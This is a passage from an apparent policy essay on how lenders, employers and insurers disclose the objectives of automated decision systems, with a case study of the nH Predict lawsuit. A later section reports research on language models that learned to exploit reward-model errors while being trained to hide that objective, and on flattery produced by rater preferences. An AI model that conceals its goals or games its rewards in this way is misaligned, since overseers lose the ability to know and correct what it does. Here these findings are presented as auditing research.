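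She would also know that offering to pay a higher interest rate wouldn't help, because the cap limits risk. She could ask whether a smaller loan or a guarantor would bring her predicted risk below 8 per cent, or whether the lender makes any loans with money the promise doesn't cover. If many applicants received similar letters, a consumer group could ask how many creditworthy people such promises exclude.

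Loi and colleagues criticise explanations that only describe what would have changed the result, because such explanations can mislead people about whether the rule is justified. This applicant could follow the advice about her card balances without learning that there was a rule she could question.

### Before or after the decision

If the applicant receives the statement before she applies, she can choose another lender before handing over six months of bank transactions. California's privacy regulator requires the businesses it covers to give their pre-use notice at or before the time they collect the data (CPPA, 2026). A statement sent after the decision can include her own result, and she has more reason to read it.

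The best solution is to disclose the target variable and the goal before she applies, since they might affect whether she does, and leave the 8 per cent cut-off for the refusal letter. She has nothing to compare the cut-off with until the lender has scored her, and waiting also reduces the risk of gaming.

### Individual or standard text

The sentence about the target variable can be the same for every applicant the model scores. Standard text is cheaper, and a lawyer or regulator has to check it only once.

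The sentence about the investors cannot. An applicant with a predicted risk of 20 per cent would have an expected gain of 900 − 1,380, which is a loss of $480, so the lender would have refused her without any promise. Telling her that its limit was stricter than it needed to be for a loan like hers would be false. And if the lender refused someone because it could not verify his income, the cap had nothing to do with it. The lender therefore needs at least three endings:

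- for a risk between the cap and the break-even point, the full statement above;
- for a risk above the break-even point, "We would expect to lose money on a loan at this level of risk";
- for a refusal that did not depend on the prediction, the rule that caused it.

The notice should always show the applicant's figure next to the cut-off. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law gives "credit score of 580" as an acceptable description of an automatic-denial factor. An applicant who reads that learns her score but not whether she needed 581 or 700.

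A drafter should also make clear that a cut-off applied to a prediction is part of the automated decision. Crenshaw notes that Colorado's October draft let companies use consistently applied hard cut-offs as evidence that a system had not materially influenced a decision. The Chamber wanted the state to go further and exclude tools that only apply thresholds set in advance by people. That exclusion is sensible for a fixed income limit. But a landlord who refused every tenant with a predicted risk above 8 per cent could argue that the limit made the decision, even though the landlord can't apply it without a model's prediction.

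### One sentence or layers

Many applicants will read only the first few lines, which is a reason to explain the refusal in a single sentence: "We refused you because our system put your risk of falling 90 days behind at 9 per cent, and we have promised our investors that we will stay below 8." A longer, linked explanation can include the model's version, its error rate and how the lender chose the target.

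A lender can also use a layered notice to hide what it would rather not discuss. CPPA limits this by requiring the notice itself to state the specific purpose, though businesses can put details of how the system works behind a link. Its trade-secret exemption applies only to those details, so a business can't use it to leave out the purpose. The letter itself should include anything that might change what the reader does next. A general law could use CPPA's structure and also require the notice itself to state the target variable.

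A company that uses one system for several decisions has to explain each of them. In one of the CPPA's examples, an employer uses productivity software to assign work, set pay and choose whom to demote. The employer can cover all three uses in one notice, but an employee might accept the first and strongly object to the third.

### Who writes the developer's part

A lender that bought its model could write the whole letter itself. The letter would be easier to read, and the applicant would know whom to hold responsible, but the developer is more likely to describe the model's objectives accurately.

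The lender should therefore copy the developer's sentence about the target variable, add the cut-off and its own goal, and take responsibility for the whole letter. The contract should include the developer's sentence and require the developer to tell the lender before the target changes.

A lender should not be excused because it doesn't know how its system influenced a decision. Under the Colorado department's August draft, a deployer that can't explain this influence breaks the rules. The CPPA requires service providers to help a business answer requests for information about its automated decisions.

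### Several goals at once

Most organisations want more than one thing. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) gives the example of a tool for moderating online comments, whose designers want to catch all undesirable comments, avoid accusing well-intentioned users, and treat demographic groups fairly. A stricter tool will usually catch more undesirable comments but also accuse more well-intentioned users.

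A notice that only lists the goals hides this conflict. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) argues that affected people should learn how a model's designers resolved such conflicts, with mathematics only where it conveys something essential. In a short letter, the simplest way to do this is to name the goal that was given lower priority. The lender could write, "We want to make every loan that we expect to be profitable, but our promise to investors comes first." A sentence such as "We balance growth, risk and fairness" would not help anyone predict what the lender will do.

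Some lenders combine their goals in a single score, for example by adding expected profit to a measure of repayment risk. The lender should then name both predictions in the letter and state which one counted more. If the applicant would have passed on repayment alone, the lender should tell her so, because otherwise she may spend months trying to look more reliable when the lender already considers her reliable enough.

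### A hiring tool built on a language model

The employer that used a general-purpose language model to rank 300 applicants can't copy the loan letter, because its model has no target variable for the job, only the employer's instructions. An accurate notice to a rejected applicant might read:

> We used a general-purpose language model, [name and version], to rank the 300 applications for this job. We did not train it for this job, and we have not tested whether its rankings predict who does the job well. We told it to prefer people with steady employment, because replacing supervisors who leave is expensive. It ranked you 64th, and our recruiter interviewed the top 20.

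Here the top 20 replaces the cut-off. The name and version let the applicant look up the developer's behaviour specification, if there is one. An employer that has tested the rankings should replace the admission that it hasn't with the result, and some employers may run a test just to avoid that admission.

The notice uses the wording "we told it to prefer" because the employer knows what it asked for, but not how closely the model followed the instruction or what else affected the ranking. "The model ranked you lower because of your employment gap" would be a guess, even if the model produced that explanation when the recruiter asked.

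The employer could give better reasons if it had the model score every application separately for steady employment, warehouse experience and experience managing people, and then added up the scores itself. The employer still wouldn't know exactly why an applicant got 4 out of 10 for steady employment, but it would know how many points she lost there and whether a 7 would have got her an interview.

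If the employer bought a hiring product built on somebody else's model, the supplier may have added instructions the employer has never seen. The employer's statement "We told it to prefer people with steady employment" would then be true but incomplete. The supplier should disclose any instructions it added that affect the ranking, and the employer should include them in the notice.

### Faults to look for

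The table lists three common faults, with a way to spot each one and better wording for the loan letter.

| Fault | Example | How to spot it | Better wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be true of any company | "We use technology to make fair and responsible lending decisions." | A competitor could print it unchanged | "We refuse anyone whose predicted risk is above 8 per cent." |
| It names the task and not the aim | "We use an automated system to assess applications." | The reader still has to ask, "Assess them for what?" | "Our system predicts how likely a borrower is to fall 90 days behind within two years." |
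| It leaves out the commercial goal | "We limit risk so that customers do not take on debts they cannot repay." | The stated aim does not explain the cut-off | "We have promised our investors not to make riskier loans." |

California bans generic descriptions, but a company may still be allowed to name only the task, because the CPPA rejects the phrase "to make a significant decision" only for not identifying the decision. The CPPA gives a better example in its rules on the risk assessments that businesses must write for themselves. A business can't give its purpose there as "to improve our services" unless it specifies the improvement, such as shorter waits for people who make privacy requests. Drafters of notice rules should use a specific example like this, because it names a result that somebody could measure.

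A missing commercial goal is the hardest fault to spot, since everything the statement does say may be true. The lender in this example might sincerely want to protect customers from unaffordable debt. The cut-off is the best clue that a goal is missing. If a lender writes that it only wants to avoid losing money, a regulator can ask why it turns away borrowers on whom it expects to make $279.

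## Checking that the stated objective is the real one

The woman refused a $10,000 loan can't check whether the lender's score really predicts late payment, as its letter claims. A statement of objectives can be false in three ways:

- **The deployer hides its goal.** Its staff targets, bonuses and forecasts of savings may reveal it.
- **The deployer uses the system for something other than the stated purpose.** The pattern of mistakes in its decisions may give this away.
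- **Training produced behaviour that differs from the training objective.** Someone has to test the system to find out.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth Group is the largest health insurer in the United States. Its subsidiary naviHealth makes nH Predict, software that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Several patients and families sued in November 2023. The patients all had Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for care.

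One of the patients, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at 91. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing-home care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped. Its letter said, "More inpatient days at the skilled nursing facility are not medically necessary." When he appealed, a second letter said that he could feed himself and needed little help with washing. His family paid at least $12,000 a month for his care until he died a year later. In the passages quoted in the complaint, neither letter mentions a prediction or a target for his length of stay.

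The claim about a hidden target comes from journalists at the health news site STAT, who reported in 2023 that naviHealth wanted its staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the days the software predicted. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents. The plaintiffs also say that naviHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. On a predicted stay of 17 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. If naviHealth applied the target to individual patients, its staff had almost no room to agree with a doctor who wanted a longer stay, and the prediction was in effect the decision rule.

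A UnitedHealth spokesperson told Brown (2023) that nH Predict "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps the company advise families and care providers. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations about the target and the discipline. It also denies that employees refused to show patients their nH Predict reports on the ground that the information was proprietary.

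No court has decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. He reasoned that the court would only have to ask whether UnitedHealth had kept to its own statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). The plaintiffs say the company's plan documents made that statement "without mention of any artificial intelligence", according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

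The patients can therefore continue their case largely because UnitedHealth had described its decisions in a contract document. A legislature could make statements of objectives easier to enforce by requiring deployers to include them in their contracts too. But the remaining claims are about who made the decisions, so the patients could win without the court ruling on what UnitedHealth wanted from the software.

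### Records that can reveal a goal

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on the development goals and expected benefits of nH Predict, any savings the company projected on this kind of care, and reviews by its internal AI board (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order also covers performance evaluations and pay for the staff who recommend how much care to cover. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the software's source code, data or rules.

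These are the right records for finding a hidden goal. Source code might show how nH Predict estimates a stay, but a 1 per cent target would be in a manager's performance plan. A regulator that doubted a deployer's statement could start by asking for the same records.

The order covers the period from 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. The judge cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. The timing fits the allegation but does not prove it, because other policies may have changed too. The judge left the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage for later in the case.

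The most widely repeated number in the case, a "90% error rate", is also an allegation. As Potter explains, it refers to the share of challenged denials that were reversed, not the share of all denials that were wrong. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12 per cent of denials and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. Nobody knows how many of the unappealed denials were wrong, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

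The case is still far from a trial. UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, to produce the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In September, UnitedHealth pointed out that the court had not certified the case as a class action, so for now the plaintiffs represent only themselves. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. In a similar suit against Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, the *Scheduling Order* (2026) allows arguments over class certification to run until April 2027.

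### What a system's mistakes reveal

A deployer's decisions can also show whether it uses a system for its stated purpose. Cofone and Strandburg propose looking at the system's "error profile", which separates undeserved approvals from undeserved refusals. In one of their examples, food stamps, refusing a family that needs food does more harm than feeding one that doesn't, so most of an agency's mistakes should be undeserved approvals. If most are undeserved refusals, the agency may be putting its own budget or convenience first, and Cofone and Strandburg would require it to explain.

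Suppose an insurer's software estimates, after two weeks in a nursing home, how likely each of 1,000 patients is to need more care:

| Estimated chance of needing more care | Patients | Need more care | Do not need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |

The insurer might tell patients, "We stop paying only when you are very unlikely to need more care." It would then stop paying for the 300 patients in the bottom row, including 30 of the 540 patients who need care (6 per cent), and keep paying for 190 of the 460 who don't (41 per cent).

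If its aim were instead to pay only when care is almost certainly needed, it would stop paying for the bottom two rows. It would cut off 180 of the 540 people who need care (33 per cent) and pay for only 40 of the 460 who don't (9 per cent).

The software and its predictions are identical in both cases, so testing the software would not show which aim the insurer has. A regulator could instead ask independent doctors to review a random sample of decisions. Among 50 patients who the doctors think needed more care, we would expect the insurer to have cut off about three under its stated aim and about 17 under the stricter one. If the doctors found that it had cut off 17, there might still be an innocent explanation, such as incomplete medical records, but the regulator would have good reason to demand to see the targets the insurer sets for its staff.

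Random errors don't always produce as many undeserved approvals as refusals, though Cofone and Strandburg suggest they should. If 900 applicants would repay and 100 would not, a lender that misjudges 5 per cent of each group makes 45 undeserved refusals and only five undeserved approvals. A regulator should therefore compare the lender's errors with the errors expected under the stated aim, not with an even split.

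The check also has to measure errors against the deployer's goal, not the target variable. The American hospital software predicted cost well, and its mistakes appeared only when researchers compared its scores with patients' illnesses. In lending, this is harder because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A regulator could have the lender approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise narrowly refuse, and see whether they repay.

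Cofone and Strandburg argue that publishing error rates doesn't reveal trade secrets or help people game the system, so deployers should have to publish them. They want separate rates for different social groups, because an overall error rate of 10 per cent could hide rates of 3 per cent for one group and 35 per cent for another.

### When a model learns something else

A developer can describe its training objective accurately and still be wrong about how the model behaves. Training rewards a model for what it does on the training examples, where several habits may earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an AI system trained to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the system often ran past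 it to the end of the level. It had learned to go there, which had worked just as well in training as looking for the coin.

Language models have the same problem, and their rewards are often imperfect too. If the people rating answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them, training will reward flattery as well as helpfulness. A developer that writes "we trained the model to be helpful" may be correctly describing its intentions but not what the model does.

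The employer that told a language model to prefer steady employment can test whether the model follows that instruction. It could copy 100 CVs and change one thing in each copy. If removing an employment gap moves applicants up 10 places on average, but polishing the writing moves them up 40, then writing style influences the ranking more than employment history does. The employer should tell applicants this, even if nobody can explain why the model behaves that way.

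Ordinary predictive models can also go wrong when the world changes after training. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, gives the example of the property company Zillow, which lost billions of dollars buying homes using an algorithm. Some people blame the pandemic for making the housing market behave differently from the past. Yoo therefore argues that disclosing a system's code and variables is not enough, and that developers should also report how they tested it before release and keep evaluating it afterwards. A lender can easily do a basic version of this evaluation. Out of 1,000 borrowers with a predicted risk of 5 per cent, about 50 should fall 90 days behind. If 110 do, the risk figures in the lender's letters are wrong.

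### Audits of models with hidden objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether auditors can discover an objective that a language model conceals. They trained a model on invented documents describing errors in the automated systems that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these supposed errors, including some that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

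Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could inspect its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. Most employers that rent a language model have about as much access as the fourth team, so they are poorly placed to vouch for what the model learned.

Later work has automated such audits, with mixed results. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent investigating the same model identified the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised this to 42 per cent. *AuditBench* (2026) broadens the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users. The AI investigator did best with tools that sent the model many varied messages, and tools for inspecting the model's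 internal workings helped less. This is encouraging for auditors who lack full access to a model, but success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model to hide its behaviour.

In all these studies, the researchers had planted the objective, so they knew the right answer. An auditor who finds no hidden objective in a real hiring tool can't tell whether the tool has none or the audit missed it.

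Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text might eventually provide more direct evidence. "Interpretability team priorities update" (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, December 2026) reports that such translation is proving workable and that the company already bases some of its monitoring on it. But Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A regulator could use their output to decide what to test next, but should not accept it as proof that a statement of objectives is true.

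### Explanations designed to mislead

A deployer that wants to hide an objective can produce a false explanation that fits most of its decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) called this "fairwashing". They showed that a company with an unfair model could search for a simple set of rules that gives nearly the same answers but looks fairer, and then present those rules as the explanation.

Misleading explanations can persuade even knowledgeable people. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They wrote explanations that left out both and cited correlated factors instead. Participants with legal training were almost ten times as likely to trust the model after reading a misleading explanation as after reading one that mentioned race and gender.

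Someone who sees only her own explanation can't detect the deception. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare her to someone a bouncer turns away from a nightclub, supposedly for wearing the wrong shoes. She would need to find somebody who got in wearing the same shoes. An advocacy group that collects lenders' letters could look for a lender that approved one applicant and refused another with the same predicted risk. If that lender claims to use a single cut-off, at least one of the two letters must be wrong or incomplete.

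Auditors have better methods. Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022) found that fairwashed explanations tend to match the real model noticeably better for some groups of people than for others, and used this difference to detect such explanations. Their method requires access to the model's answers, which a dishonest company could change during an audit. Bourrée and colleagues (2025) therefore advise auditors to use cases whose right answers they already know. These cases must be private, because a company could prepare for public ones. An auditor checking a lender, for example, might use another bank's old loans with known outcomes.

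### Who should check

| Who checks | What they can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Hidden goals, from staff targets, pay and contracts; misuse, from samples of decisions | May lack staff or wait for complaints |
| Auditor hired by the deployer | Misuse and unexpected behaviour | Depends on the client for access and payment |
| Court | Hidden goals, from documents and testimony | Slow, and somebody has to sue |
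| Researchers and advocates | Unexpected behaviour; contradictions between letters | Rarely see internal records |

The regulator should have the main responsibility for checking, because it can demand a deployer's internal records without waiting for a lawsuit. The technical files that the EU's AI Act requires would give European regulators a starting point, but developers write those files themselves. A regulator without enough technical staff could choose the auditors and charge deployers for their work. That would avoid the problem in New York City, where some employers paid for an audit of their hiring tools and then decided not to publish it.

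Employees are another important source of evidence about a system's real objective. The alleged nH Predict target became public because journalists obtained internal information, not because an auditor tested the software. A disclosure law should therefore protect employees who report that a statement of objectives is false.

### Making a false statement costly

If a deployer gains *G* from a false statement and has a probability *p* of being caught, a fine *F* makes the lie unprofitable only if

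*F* > *G* / *p*

Say a lender earns an extra $2 million a year by hiding that it looks for profitable borrowers. If it has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $40 million to deter it. If random inspections raise that chance to 50 per cent, the fine only has to exceed $4 million. New York City's hiring law allows a maximum fine of $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A fine of that size would not deter this lender even if it were certain to be caught.

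Lawsuits by affected people can add to the cost of a false statement, but those people may struggle to prove how much money they lost because of it. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over its use of the nH Predict software argue that customers overpaid for their insurance because they did not know the company would use the software on their claims. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company add this defence without deciding whether it applies.

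A legislature could avoid much of this argument by setting a fixed payment for each false notice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already allows $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation. At $200 each, 20,000 false refusal letters would cost a lender $4 million. But since the Supreme Court decided *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), people suing in federal court must show that a violation caused them concrete harm, even if the statute sets the payment. The regulator should therefore be able to collect penalties too.

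The law should reserve its largest penalties for deployers and developers that knew a statement was false or avoided finding out. If a developer faced the same fine whenever its model behaved unexpectedly, it would have a reason not to test the model. The law should require regular tests and prompt corrections, and punish companies that skip the tests or conceal the results.

Whatever the cause, the deployer should have to send a corrected notice to everyone who received the false one and reopen the appeal period. A fine paid to the state would not help a woman who spent months paying down her credit cards because a lender hid its interest in profit.
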